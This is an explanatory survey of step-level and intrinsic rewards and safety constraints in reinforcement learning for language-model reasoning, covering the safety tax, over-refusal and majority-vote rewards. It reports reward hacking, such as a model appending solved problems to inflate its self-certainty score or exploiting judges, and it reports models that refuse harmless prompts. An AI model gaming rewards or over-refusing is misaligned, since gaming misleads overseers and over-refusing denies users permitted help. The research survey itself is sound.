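# Safety and value constraints in step-level rewards for language model reasoning

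## What step-level rewards, intrinsic rewards and safety constraints are

A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers now train many of these models to write out their working, called the reasoning trace, before they answer. A step is one unit of the trace, such as a sentence or a line of arithmetic. Much of the training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem several times, a scoring rule gives each attempt a number called the reward, and the training program adjusts the model to make text like the high-scoring attempts more likely.

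Developers can reward a language model for a whole response or for individual steps, and a reward for an individual step is called a step-level reward. The reward can come from an answer key, from a second model that acts as a judge, or from the model's own outputs and probabilities, in which case it is called intrinsic. These rewards need not take safety into account. For example, a reward for correct chemistry is the same for a correct synthesis of aspirin as for a correct synthesis of a nerve agent. A safety constraint is an added requirement that the reasoning or the answer avoid specified harms, and a value constraint is the same kind of requirement drawn from a moral principle. Researchers have not settled whether developers can add these constraints without making the model worse at mathematics, coding and other reasoning.

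### Reinforcement learning on reasoning traces

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the simplest form of the method. The Chinese company DeepSeek took a model that had learned only to predict text, gave it problems in mathematics, coding and logic, and sampled 16 responses to each question. Two equally weighted rules set the reward by checking whether the final answer was correct and whether the working was between the required tags. DeepSeek gave the model no demonstrations of how to reason. During training, its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its reasoning traces also grew longer, with more checking and more changes of approach.

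*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) formally defines the state as the prompt plus every token so far and the action as the next token. The goal of training is to find the model parameters with the highest expected total reward. The textbook account in *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) gives the simplest update rule, which subtracts a baseline from the reward and scales the change in every token's probability by the difference. Responses that score above the baseline therefore become more probable, and those that score below it become less probable. Because a single reward may apply to thousands of tokens, a wrong final answer gives every token the same downward push, including those in correct steps.

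### Outcome rewards and step-level rewards

Suppose the problem is this: Ana buys 4 packs of 6 pens, gives away 10 pens, then buys 5 more. How many pens does she have? The answer is 19, and a model writes:

1. 4 × 6 = 24
2. 24 − 10 = 16
3. 14 + 5 = 19

Step 2 is wrong, since 24 − 10 is 14. Step 3 then uses 14 anyway and the answer comes out right.

An outcome reward depends only on the final answer, so this response earns 1, the same as a flawless one. A step-level reward gives its steps 1, 0 and 1 if the grader compares each calculation with a worked solution. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) lists this case, a mistake in the middle followed by a correct answer, as one reason to prefer step-wise rewards. In the notation of Pan and colleagues, an outcome reward is zero at every token except the last, while a step-level reward can be non-zero at the last token of each step.

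Graders score steps in different ways. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) argues that the correctness of later steps is ill-defined because they inherit an earlier error, so it labels the solution up to each step. The pen solution scores 1, 0, 0 under that rule. If the model had carried its error through and written 16 + 5 = 21, the outcome reward would be 0 for the whole response, and the correct first step would earn no credit.

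*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared feedback on final answers with feedback on each step, using GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. With the help of reward models, the two approaches had similar final-answer error rates, 16.6% for outcome feedback and 14.8% for step-by-step feedback. They differed more in how often the reasoning behind correct answers contained a mistake. Human raters found at least one wrong step in 12.4% of cases for the best model trained directly on final answers, which started from a few worked examples in its prompt, and in 3.8% for the best process-based method. These figures are noisy, since the 12.4% falls to 2.1% if both raters had to spot the mistake and rises to 22.8% if one was enough.

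The pen problem has a safety counterpart. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model can refuse a malicious request in its final answer but still spell out harmful details in the reasoning before it. A check on the answer alone would pass that response.

There is some evidence that step-level scoring also improves accuracy, but it is patchy. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) collected 800,000 human labels for individual steps and trained a grader on them. Using this grader to pick the best of many candidate solutions solved 78.2% of a sample from MATH, a set of competition problems, which was more than a grader trained on final answers achieved. They did no reinforcement learning on the model that wrote the solutions, so the result is evidence only about grading. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul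 (2026) did use reinforcement learning, on one small model with half a billion parameters. Step rewards alone gave 63.73% accuracy on GSM8K, against 53.75% for outcome rewards alone. They write in the abstract that step rewards also produced more valid traces, but their own measurements on 45 questions show the opposite (22% of traces valid, against 40%). They also averaged the step scores into one number per response, so the model was rewarded for whole responses rather than individual steps.

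GSM8K includes worked solutions that can be used to score steps, but most tasks don't. Developers therefore often train a process reward model, a second model that grades steps. *VeriGate* (2026) says that outcome rewards are sparse but hard to cheat when the check is sound, while process reward models give denser feedback but can be biased, miscalibrated and open to reward hacking. In reward hacking, the model being trained raises its score without getting better at the task.

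### Three sources of reward

A verifiable reward comes from an outside check. In the *DeepSeek-R1* run, a rule compared the number in the answer box with the known solution, and for programming problems a compiler ran the code against test cases. DeepSeek chose not to use learned reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen models exploit them during large-scale training. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) notes that exact checkers exist for final answers in mathematics and for unit tests in code, but not for proofs, open-ended answers or most of alignment, the work of making models behave as people intend.

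Where no checker exists, developers use a model as a judge. For harmlessness, DeepSeek collected 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe and trained a judge to distinguish them. The judge gives one score to the entire response, including the reasoning. DeepSeek used rewards from judges only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 training updates because it found that longer use may lead to reward hacking. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) appears to support that caution. Models trained against a standard judge kept scoring higher with that judge while their scores from a separate gold-standard judge began to fall. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* adds that judges are often overconfident, that the order of the options can affect their judgments and that a single token can cause a wrong judgment.

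There is no answer key for harm, so most safety constraints depend on a judge. This is not always clear from what a reward is called. For example, Sun and colleagues call their four safety rewards "verifiable", but a large language model acts as the judge and assigns the scores.

*Verifier-Free RL for LLMs via Intrinsic Gradient-Norm Reward* (2026) defines intrinsic rewards as rewards the model itself generates. They need no checker or judge. For example, in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) rewarded a model for self-certainty, a measure of how confidently it predicts its own next tokens. Other methods use majority voting, which rewards the answer the model gives most often. Intrinsic rewards need not be step-level; Zhao and colleagues average self-certainty over all the tokens in a response to produce a single score. Such a score also does not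 measure harm, and a model can be confident in a harmful answer.

### GRPO and the advantage

Most of the experiments turn rewards into updates with group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Older methods train an extra model, about as large as the first, to estimate what reward to expect. GRPO drops it. The program samples a group of responses to the same prompt and compares them with each other. The advantage of response i is

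Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

where rᵢ is its reward and the mean and standard deviation run over the group. Take four responses with rewards 1, 1, 0, 0. The mean is 0.5, so the deviations are +0.5, +0.5, −0.5 and −0.5. The standard deviation is also 0.5, and the advantages are +1, +1, −1, −1. (This uses the population standard deviation. The sample version, which divides by three instead of four, gives about ±0.87.) Every token in the two correct responses gets an upward push and every token in the two wrong ones a downward push. GRPO also limits how far one update can move the model and penalizes drift from a reference copy.

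Comparing rewards within the group keeps an easy prompt from outweighing a hard one, but it also means the model learns nothing from a group whose rewards are identical. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that when all the responses to a prompt share the same outcome, the outcome advantage is zero and any learning has to come from the step scores.

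The pen problem illustrates this when the flawed solution is grouped with one flawless three-step solution. Both reach 19, so outcome rewards give both an advantage of zero. *DeepSeekMath* also has a step-level version of GRPO, which normalizes all the step rewards in the group and gives each token the sum of the normalized rewards from its own step onward. The step rewards are 1, 0, 1 for the flawed solution and 1, 1, 1 for the flawless one. After normalization, each 1 becomes about +0.45 and the 0 becomes about −2.24. Tokens in the flawed solution then get −1.34 in step 1, −1.79 in step 2 and +0.45 in step 3, while those in the flawless one get +1.34, +0.89 and +0.45. The bad step gets the largest penalty, but the step that led to it is also penalized, even though it was correct. The arithmetic would be the same if the 0 marked a harmful step instead of a wrong one.

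### Three ways to add a constraint

The simplest constraint is a fixed penalty. The program subtracts a set amount from the reward whenever a response breaks the rule:

reward = task reward − λ × violation

Here the violation is 1 for an unsafe response and 0 for a safe one, and the developer chooses the weight λ in advance. A ranking rule is stricter because it scores every safe response above every unsafe one and uses correctness only to order responses within each class. The table applies both methods to the same four rewards, with a penalty of 0.5 for the first and scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0, from best to worst, for the ranking rule.

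| Response | Advantage with no constraint | With a fixed penalty of 0.5 | With the ranking rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct, unsafe | +1 | +0.45 | −0.45 |
| Correct, safe | +1 | +1.34 | +1.34 |
| Wrong, safe | −1 | −0.45 | +0.45 |
| Wrong, unsafe | −1 | −1.34 | −1.34 |

With the penalty at 0.5, training still makes the correct but unsafe response more probable, because the penalty is too small compared with the point for a correct answer. If λ is above 1, the fixed penalty produces the same order as the ranking rule. But as the third row shows, training with the ranking rule makes a wrong answer more probable because it is safe, and that answer might be only a refusal. In GRPO, neither form of the constraint has any effect on a prompt if all four responses are unsafe. A fixed penalty, for example, lowers every reward by the same amount, so the advantages do not change.

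The remaining form is a limit on how often violations may occur. The developer asks for the highest average task reward subject to

average violations ≤ d

with d set at, say, 2%. Bista works through both the fixed penalty and the limit for controllers of communication networks, where the limit might cap how often delays exceed a maximum. The algebra is the same for text. A limit does not by itself score any single response, so the program has to enforce it indirectly, usually through a penalty whose weight (a Lagrange multiplier) rises while violations exceed the limit and falls once they drop below it. The appeal is that d means something to a person in a way that λ = 0.5 does not. The weakness is that an average can hide a cluster: a model could stay under 2% overall and break the rule nearly every time on one rare kind of request.

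The shape of an added reward term also matters. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports training against a judge that never received the hidden reasoning. A bonus for the shortest trace drove the average trace from 6,020 characters to zero while the judge's score improved. A target that discouraged both long and short traces still cut reasoning by 60% and lowered the AIME score by more than 25 points. The resulting advice was to penalize only traces whose length falls outside a permitted range and give no reward for changes within it. Applying this lesson to safety is a guess, since length is not harm, but there is a similar temptation to reward a model for being ever "safer" on prompts that were already harmless.

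### Safety tax and over-refusal

*Safety Tax* (2025) gave a name to the loss of reasoning ability that follows safety training. Sun and colleagues define it exactly:

safety tax = max(0, reasoning score before safety training − reasoning score after)

If a model's score on a mathematics test drops from 60% to 53%, the tax is 7 points, and if the score rises to 62%, there is no tax. Added reward terms unrelated to safety can also lower performance, as DeepSeek's reward for keeping the trace in one language did slightly.

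The definition can miss a loss in reasoning performance when safety and reasoning are trained together. Suppose a model's score rises from 60% to 64% with a safety reward but would have reached 70% without it. The formula returns zero, even though the constraint lowered the final score by 6 points. Comparing the model with an otherwise identical one trained on the reasoning reward alone would reveal the loss. Sun and colleagues make a similar comparison within their method, between each update and the one that the reasoning reward alone would have produced.

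A model can have a low safety tax and a low attack success rate (the share of harmful test prompts that draw a harmful response) and still over-refuse, meaning that it refuses harmless requests. A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero. Mathematics scores would reveal that problem, but they would miss a model that solves equations and refuses to explain how to kill a frozen computer process. Measuring over-refusal therefore takes a separate set of prompts that are harmless but look alarming. Sun and colleagues count both increased over-refusal and lost reasoning ability as drawbacks of safety training. Bista lists over-refusal among the common failures of training on human preferences and names a safety reward that outweighs the others as the likely cause.

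### Three questions for each experiment

Experiments that use reinforcement learning for reasoning differ in what supplies the reward (the model itself, an outside check or a judge), whether it scores single steps or the whole response, and how any safety constraint is applied (as a penalty, a ranking rule or a limit on violations). *DeepSeek-R1* takes its reasoning reward from outside checks and its safety reward from a judge, scores whole responses, and adds the safety score to the other rewards. Zhao and colleagues take the reward from the model itself, also score whole responses, and include no safety constraint. Neither experiment can show what happens when a safety constraint is combined with an intrinsic, step-level reward.

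## What safety training costs when it follows reasoning training

Developers often train a model to reason first and make it safe afterwards, and some of the clearest measurements of lost reasoning ability come from models trained in this order. Most of these experiments use supervised fine-tuning, which adjusts the model to make each token in a set of example responses more likely. They show how large the loss can get and how much it varies with the data and the training method, but they are not evidence about intrinsic rewards because they involve no reward.

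### The Safety Tax experiments

In *Safety Tax*, from March 2025, a team at the Georgia Institute of Technology started with s1.1-32B, an open reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. Its developers had fine-tuned an ordinary chat model, Qwen-32B-instruct, on problems with long worked solutions. The Georgia Tech team tested reasoning on AIME 2024, MATH500 (500 competition problems) and GPQA (multiple-choice science questions at PhD level). To test safety, they gave the model 1,000 harmful prompts from the BeaverTails collection. The harmful score is the percentage of answers that a moderation model flagged.

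The team then fine-tuned s1.1-32B on one of two safety datasets, each with 1,000 harmful requests and responses to them. They built the first, DirectRefusal, by giving every request the same one-line reasoning trace, "I should not answer this question!", followed by a refusal. The second was a sample from SafeChain, an older dataset whose long and varied traces came from a larger DeepSeek model. One trace covers why someone would want classified FBI information, the relevant law and how to refuse politely. The team trained the model on all 1,000 examples five times, with no weights frozen.

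| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average accuracy | Harmful score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen-32B-instruct, before reasoning training | 16.67 | 40.40 | 65.20 | 40.76 | 16.70 |
| s1.1-32B, after reasoning training | 40.00 | 58.59 | 91.60 | 63.40 | 60.40 |
| s1.1-32B + DirectRefusal | 13.33 | 35.35 | 48.80 | 32.49 | 0.80 |
| s1.1-32B + SafeChain | 30.00 | 51.52 | 87.40 | 56.31 | 30.80 |

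Reasoning training raised average accuracy by 22.6 points, but it also raised the harmful score from 16.70 to 60.40. Safety training with DirectRefusal then removed nearly all the harmful answers but lowered accuracy by 30.9 points, leaving the model worse on all three tests than before reasoning training. SafeChain lowered accuracy by 7.1 points and only halved the harmful score. These accuracy losses are what Sun and colleagues define as the safety tax. The AIME figures are noisy because the test has only 30 problems, so the fall from 40.00 to 13.33 means the model solved 4 problems instead of 12. The fall on MATH500 is much too large to be due to chance.

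The team repeated the test on two other reasoning models built from the same chat model, this time with GPQA as the only reasoning benchmark. DirectRefusal lowered DeepSeek32B's GPQA score by 15.2 points (55.56 to 40.40) and LIMO32B's by 14.6 points (49.49 to 34.85), compared with 23.2 for s1.1-32B. SafeChain lowered DeepSeek32B's score by only 1.0 point, but the model's harmful score fell only from 50.70 to 42.10. LIMO32B lost 8.1 points on GPQA after SafeChain training, and its harmful score rose slightly, from 29.50 to 30.50.

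The harmful score covers some fairly mild material. One of the team's examples of a harmful exchange is a user asking for the f-word in Spanish, so 60.40 doesn't mean the model helped with something dangerous three times out of five. Still, other researchers have also found that reasoning models are less safe. In *Beyond SFT*, Jia, Baracaldo and Liu (2025) gave adversarial questions to two models of the same size and architecture and scored the responses from 0 to 1, with 1 the safest. On questions about deception, the reasoning model scored 0.35 and the ordinary chat model 0.91. They also tested Qwen3-8B, which can answer with or without reasoning first. It scored 0.71 with reasoning and 0.90 without. Both modes use the same weights, so writing out a trace seems to add some risk by itself.

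### Rewriting the safety data

To explain why training on a thousand refusals damages a model's mathematics, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) conjecture in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* that the training text is too unlike the model's own. (Huang also led the *Safety Tax* work.) On this view, imitating another model's traces, or a fixed template, changes how the model writes in general, including how it works through a mathematics problem.

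Their method, distribution-grounded refinement or DGR, keeps the requests and has the model reword the responses before training on them:

1. The model receives each original trace with an instruction to express it in its own words, and then does the same for each answer.
2. A filter rejects rewrites that run past 5,000 tokens, as well as those with phrases such as "let me rewrite", where the model is commenting on the task instead of doing it. The original text stays in place of a rejected rewrite.
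3. Supervised fine-tuning proceeds as before on the new text.

The edits can be tiny. In one DirectRefusal example, the stock trace became "For safety, I must not answer this question."

Xie and colleagues applied safety training to s1.1-7B, a smaller relative of s1.1-32B, using DirectRefusal and two other datasets. STAR-1 has 1,000 examples with long traces, written by DeepSeek-R1, that refer to safety policies. R1-ACT has 959 examples with traces that include a judgment, in set phrases, of whether the request is harmful. Before safety training, the model averaged 57.8% on four reasoning tests. On three safety tests, it gave safe responses to an average of 38.3% of harmful prompts.

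| Safety dataset | Reasoning, original text | Reasoning, rewritten text | Gain in points | Relative gain | Safe responses, original → rewritten |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 48.7% | 30.2 | 163% | 99.5% → 96.3% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 42.3% | 21.2 | 100% | 98.4% → 98.4% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% | 3.4 | 8% | 98.4% → 98.1% |

The abstract gives the gains over ordinary safety training as "+30.2%" and "+21.2%". These are percentage points, so the relative gains are much larger. The original model was still 9 to 16 points better at reasoning than any of the rewritten versions. The safety figures also depend on the test. On BeaverTails, the R1-ACT model gave harmful answers to 40% of the prompts, with or without rewriting.

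Xie and colleagues tested the link with distribution shift by comparing responses to MATH500 problems before and after safety training, using two measures of shared wording and two of similar meaning. In the first experiment, as the number of original DirectRefusal training examples rose from 100 to 600, the responses became less like the original model's and accuracy fell from 56.6% to 16.4%. In the second, they kept the total at 600 examples and raised the share that had been rewritten from 0% to 100%. Similarity mostly recovered, and accuracy rose from 29.0% to 66.4%.

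The second experiment is good evidence that rewriting helps. I put less weight on the correlation with similarity, because a model that can no longer solve a problem will write something different whatever caused it to fail.

Xie and colleagues attribute the low overlap in wording to models repeating stock refusal lines from the safety data. If they also did this on mathematics problems, some of the lost accuracy comes from over-refusal rather than lost ability. The two experiments seem to share a condition (600 examples, none rewritten), but accuracy in that condition is 16.4% in one and 29.0% in the other, so small differences between runs are weak evidence of a real effect.

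The two datasets in the table that gained most from rewriting are the two built on repeated phrases. Rewriting recovered only 3.4 of the 17.1 points lost by training on STAR-1, which has varied traces. Perhaps rewriting helps mainly by breaking up a template that the model would otherwise see a thousand times. This explanation fits the conjecture about unfamiliar text but is narrower.

### Letting the model write its own refusals

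Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *THINKSAFE*, drop the outside text. Before each harmful prompt, they add an instruction that tells the model the prompt is harmful and it should refuse. The model then writes its own trace and refusal. It responds to harmless prompts as usual. They discard responses that a separate safety classifier marks as unsafe and train the model on the rest with the instruction removed, so that it learns to refuse without it.

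Lee and colleagues also give the idea a mathematical form. For a given prompt, let p be the model's own distribution over responses, α the probability that one of them passes the safety filter, and p⁺ the distribution of those that pass. For any distribution r of safe training responses,

KL(r ‖ p) = −log α + KL(r ‖ p⁺)

where KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another. The first term is the unavoidable cost of filtering. If 80% of responses pass, it is −log 0.8, or about 0.22. The second term is zero only when the training responses follow the model's own filtered distribution, so text from another source adds distance. The refusal instruction adds some too, because it changes which refusals the model writes. Lee and colleagues caution that this distance does not determine reasoning performance on its own.

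They trained seven models from the Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1-Distill families. The DeepSeek-R1-Distill models are smaller models that learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. The table shows results for two of the seven. The harmful rate is the mean of three tests, and the over-refusal rate comes from a fourth.

| Safety data | R1-Distill-8B: harmful | Over-refusal | Reasoning | Qwen3-4B: harmful | Over-refusal | Reasoning |
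| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 52.0% | 0.4% | 67.7% | 29.8% | 0.8% | 74.5% |
| DirectRefusal | 21.9% | 50.0% | 62.9% | 24.2% | 32.0% | 74.3% |
| SafeChain | 44.4% | 1.6% | 64.1% | 41.5% | 2.0% | 73.9% |
| STAR-1 | 14.1% | 12.0% | 64.5% | 24.9% | 6.8% | 74.6% |
| ThinkSafe | 24.9% | 1.6% | 67.6% | 5.8% | 2.8% | 77.2% |

ThinkSafe did well on both models, although STAR-1 made R1-Distill-8B safer while lowering its reasoning score by about 3 points. A swap experiment is more informative about the cause. Lee and colleagues had R1-Distill-1.5B write the safety data for Qwen3-1.7B, using the same instruction and filter. Qwen3-1.7B lost 22.6 points of reasoning, which would take it from 64.9% to about 42%. R1-Distill-1.5B is the weaker reasoner, but it scores 53.8%, so imitating a weaker model can't be the whole explanation for the loss.

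Training on unfamiliar text does not always damage reasoning, however. Lee and colleagues measured perplexity, which is higher when a text is harder for a model to predict. For Qwen3-1.7B, it was 7.35 on the STAR-1 data and 1.55 on ThinkSafe's. After training on STAR-1, the model scored 65.0% on reasoning, slightly above its original 64.9% and the 64.4% it scored after training on ThinkSafe's data.

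### How much of the model the training changes

s1.1-32B lost 30.9 points after training on DirectRefusal, while Qwen3-4B lost almost none. One large difference between the experiments is that Lee and colleagues used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them.

| Experiment with DirectRefusal | Model | Weights trained | Average reasoning | Change in points |
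| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Safety Tax* | s1.1-32B | All | 63.4% → 32.5% | −30.9 |
| Xie and colleagues | s1.1-32B | All | 68.4% → 47.0% | −21.4 |
| Xie and colleagues | s1.1-7B | All | 57.8% → 18.5% | −39.3 |
| Lee and colleagues | R1-Distill-8B | LoRA | 67.7% → 62.9% | −4.7 |
| Lee and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | LoRA | 74.5% → 74.3% | −0.2 |
| Lee and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | LoRA | 76.1% → 78.0% | +1.9 |

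The models and tests differ between rows, so the table alone isn't enough to settle the question. Even the two s1.1-32B rows give different MATH500 accuracies after DirectRefusal, 48.8% in one and 74.4% in the other.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, ran the controlled comparison. They trained the same three models, with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters, on DirectRefusal with each method. LoRA replaces a weight matrix W with

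W′ = W + (α/r)BA

where training changes only the thin matrices B and A, r caps the rank of the correction, and α is a scaling constant. With r = 1, each matrix can change along only one direction. That was enough to make the models about as safe as full fine-tuning did, while their scores in mathematics, science and coding stayed close to the original. There were slight drops for the 14B model on coding and the 8B model on AIME.

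Xue and Mirzasoleiman suggest that refusing is a simple behaviour that needs only a small change to the weights, whereas full fine-tuning also disturbs weights that reasoning depends on. In the 14B model, full fine-tuning spread its changes over the equivalent of 40 to 100 directions in most layers. They also expect LoRA to work best when the skill to be preserved is spread over many directions. Consistent with this, LoRA gave no such advantage on a small chat model where the skill to be preserved was following instructions.

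LoRA does not make up for flaws in the training data, though. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, which all used LoRA, training on DirectRefusal still made Qwen3-4B refuse 32% of harmless prompts and Qwen3-0.6B refuse 84%. DirectRefusal contains only refusals, so the model never trains on a request that it should answer.

Good data also do not fully prevent full fine-tuning from weakening reasoning. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, repeated ThinkSafe with all the weights trainable. All five models lost reasoning ability, with drops of 0.7 to 7.4 points in an average score that included coding. They also became safer than under LoRA. R1-Distill-8B's harmful rate fell to 10.0%, against 24.9% in Lee and colleagues' LoRA version, so LoRA may have preserved more reasoning there partly because it changed the model's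 behaviour less.

The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, may also contribute to the loss in reasoning. Xie and colleagues' 7B model lost 17.1 points after training on STAR-1. Jia and colleagues also went through STAR-1 five times with a 7B model, at a tenth of the learning rate, and its average reasoning score did not change. The two models had learned to reason from different data, so the comparison is suggestive at most.

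### Supervised training against reinforcement learning

Jia and colleagues set out to show that reinforcement learning is the better way to add safety. They used the prompts from STAR-1, an algorithm similar to GRPO called REINFORCE++, and a separate, publicly available reward model. The table gives safety on their adversarial questions and the average score on four reasoning tests (GPQA, MATH500 and two years of AIME).

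| Training | R1-Distill-7B: safety | Reasoning | Qwen3-8B: safety | Reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.37 | 54.5% | 0.73 | 67.7% |
| Supervised, SafeChain | 0.37 | 52.7% | 0.49 | 64.7% |
| Supervised, R2D-R1 | 0.56 | 50.6% | 0.75 | 59.9% |
| Supervised, STAR-1 | 0.76 | 54.5% | 0.78 | 68.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, STAR-1 prompts | 0.78 | 55.9% | 0.81 | 68.5% |

Reinforcement learning scored higher on reasoning for both models, but it beat supervised training on STAR-1 by only 1.4 and 0.4 points. The best and worst supervised datasets differed by more, 3.9 and 8.2 points. Jia and colleagues conclude that supervised training degrades reasoning. Their results support this for SafeChain and R2D-R1, another dataset with long traces, but not for STAR-1. Training on STAR-1 lowered some scores, such as GPQA on R1-Distill-7B, and raised others.

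Safety training with reinforcement learning can also weaken reasoning. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, trained four models with ordinary GRPO and a safety reward. Average reasoning scores rose on Qwen3-4B (74.5% to 75.7%) and Qwen3-8B (76.1% to 78.1%), but fell on R1-Distill-7B (69.2% to 67.5%) and R1-Distill-8B (67.7% to 63.3%). R1-Distill-8B also refused 25.6% of harmless prompts after training, up from 0.4%.

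They trace part of the trouble to groups in which every response is unsafe, which give GRPO nothing to compare. If the model responds safely to a prompt with probability p, a group of G responses contains both safe and unsafe ones with probability

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

If each response has a 5% chance of being safe, a group of eight has about a 34% chance of containing at least one safe response. In a preliminary study by Chen and colleagues, half of all groups contained only unsafe responses. Their remedy includes supervised training on a safe reference response for harmful prompts and a penalty for drifting from the original model on harmless ones. R1-Distill-8B trained this way scored 67.9% on reasoning, and its over-refusal rate stayed at 0.4%.

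These results suggest that a large safety tax is avoidable. The losses of 20 points or more after DirectRefusal all come from supervised training of every weight on a single repeated trace. With varied or self-written data, or a restricted update, the change is usually a few points in either direction. The main exception is the swap between Qwen3-1.7B and R1-Distill-1.5B, which shows that LoRA does not protect against badly matched data. Nearly all of this evidence comes from models with 32 billion parameters or fewer.

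### Whole responses and individual steps

None of these experiments rewards or penalizes individual reasoning steps. Supervised fine-tuning gives every token in an example the same weight. Lee and colleagues' filter accepts or rejects a complete response, and Chen and colleagues label each response safe or unsafe. Jia and colleagues describe their reward model as giving token-level signals, but their written objective has one reward for the trace and answer together.

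In Fu and colleagues' method, the model writes a response, and a frozen copy that has been told to refuse provides its own probabilities for each token. Training moves the model's probabilities towards the copy's. The method scored 3.0 points higher on reasoning, on average, and 4.0 points higher on a combined safety measure than their full fine-tuning version of ThinkSafe. On 500 harmful prompts, the copy's probabilities differed most from the original model's in the first 10 tokens, at words such as "Sure" and "Here", and the difference faded after about 30 tokens.

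That shows where a model commits to helping or refusing, not where the harm appears. Jia and colleagues found that final answers were safer than complete responses, so some of the harm must be in the reasoning traces. They did not identify the steps responsible, and their work does not show whether penalizing only those steps would reduce reasoning ability less than training on whole refusals does.

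## What intrinsic rewards do to safety when no constraint is attached

An intrinsic reward needs no answer key, so developers can apply it to any prompt, including a harmful one. Training can then make the model safer or less safe, depending on what the reward happens to favour. Most of the evidence concerns majority voting and confidence rewards such as self-certainty.

### Self-certainty

At each position in a response, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. Self-certainty measures how far these probabilities are from being equal and averages the result over the response. For a response o to a question q,

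self-certainty(o | q) = (1/|o|) Σᵢ KL(U ‖ pᵢ)

where |o| is the number of tokens in the response, pᵢ is the model's set of probabilities for token i, and U gives every token the same probability. If the vocabulary had only four tokens, probabilities of 25% each would score 0, a split of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% would score 0.43, and a split of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% would score 2.08. The score at a position does not depend on which token the model then writes.

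Zhao and colleagues' method, Intuitor, samples seven solutions to each problem and runs GRPO with self-certainty as the reward instead of correctness. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, on 7,500 problems from MATH. For comparison, they also ran GRPO with a reward for matching the correct answer, and separately with a reward for matching the model's most common answer. LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems, and CRUXEval-O tests whether a model can predict a program's output.

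| Reward | GSM8K | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval-O |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 67.3% | 54.4% | 9.3% | 23.6% |
| Correct answer | 82.6% | 63.6% | 8.5% | 34.1% |
| Most common answer | 82.0% | 63.6% | 8.6% | 29.9% |
| Self-certainty | 79.2% | 61.2% | 15.3% | 41.6% |

Self-certainty came within 4 points of the correct-answer reward in mathematics and beat it on code, even though all the training problems were mathematical. *Verifier-Free RL for LLMs via Intrinsic Gradient-Norm Reward* repeated the comparison on the same base model and got similar results. However, its run with Intuitor, the method that uses self-certainty as the reward, also lowered the score on MMLU-Pro, a multi-subject exam, from 36.9% to 24.5%. Zhao and colleagues had seen no such drop. None of these benchmarks measures safety.

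Zhao and colleagues also found that when a frozen copy of the original model calculated self-certainty, the model in training learned to raise its score by appending an already solved problem to its answer. Accuracy collapsed after about 100 updates. Training stayed stable when the current version of the model calculated the score instead.

### Majority voting

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang et al., 2025) introduced test-time reinforcement learning, which trains a model on test questions without giving it the answers. For each question, the method samples 64 responses from the model and uses the most common final answer as the label. A response earns 1 if its answer matches the label and 0 otherwise, and GRPO then trains the model on 32 of the responses.

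This raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024 and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH500. Its GPQA score fell from 29.1% to 27.7%.

The method can work even when the majority answer it uses as a label is usually wrong. At the start of training on AIME, the majority answer was correct for only 37% of problems, yet 92% of the individual rewards matched what a real answer key would have given. The model's wrong answers were scattered, so when the label was wrong, most of them differed from it and correctly received a reward of 0, which Zuo and colleagues call a "lucky hit".

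Still, the vote rewards whatever the model already tends to say. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out how far this can go. If the model gives the majority answer with probability p, and training fully optimizes the reward against a drift penalty of weight β, then

new odds = e^(1/β) × p / (1 − p)

With β = 1, a 60% majority grows to 80%, then 92%, then 97%. A real update produces only part of each increase. If the majority answer never changes, the model eventually gives that answer every time, whether or not it is right.

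Training on one problem can change the majority answer on another. After training, Zuo et al.'s models were more accurate than the majority vote of the original models. He et al. used a related confidence reward to train a model separately on each of six problems where the highest-scoring response was usually wrong. The training still corrected the model's answers to two problems it had not trained on.

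*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that taking more votes does not fix a wrong majority. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model gives the correct one 30% of the time. By the paper's bound, a vote of 65 samples then picks the wrong answer at least 99% of the time. If a model refused a harmful request 30% of the time and all its compliant responses counted as one answer, the vote would pick compliance just as often.

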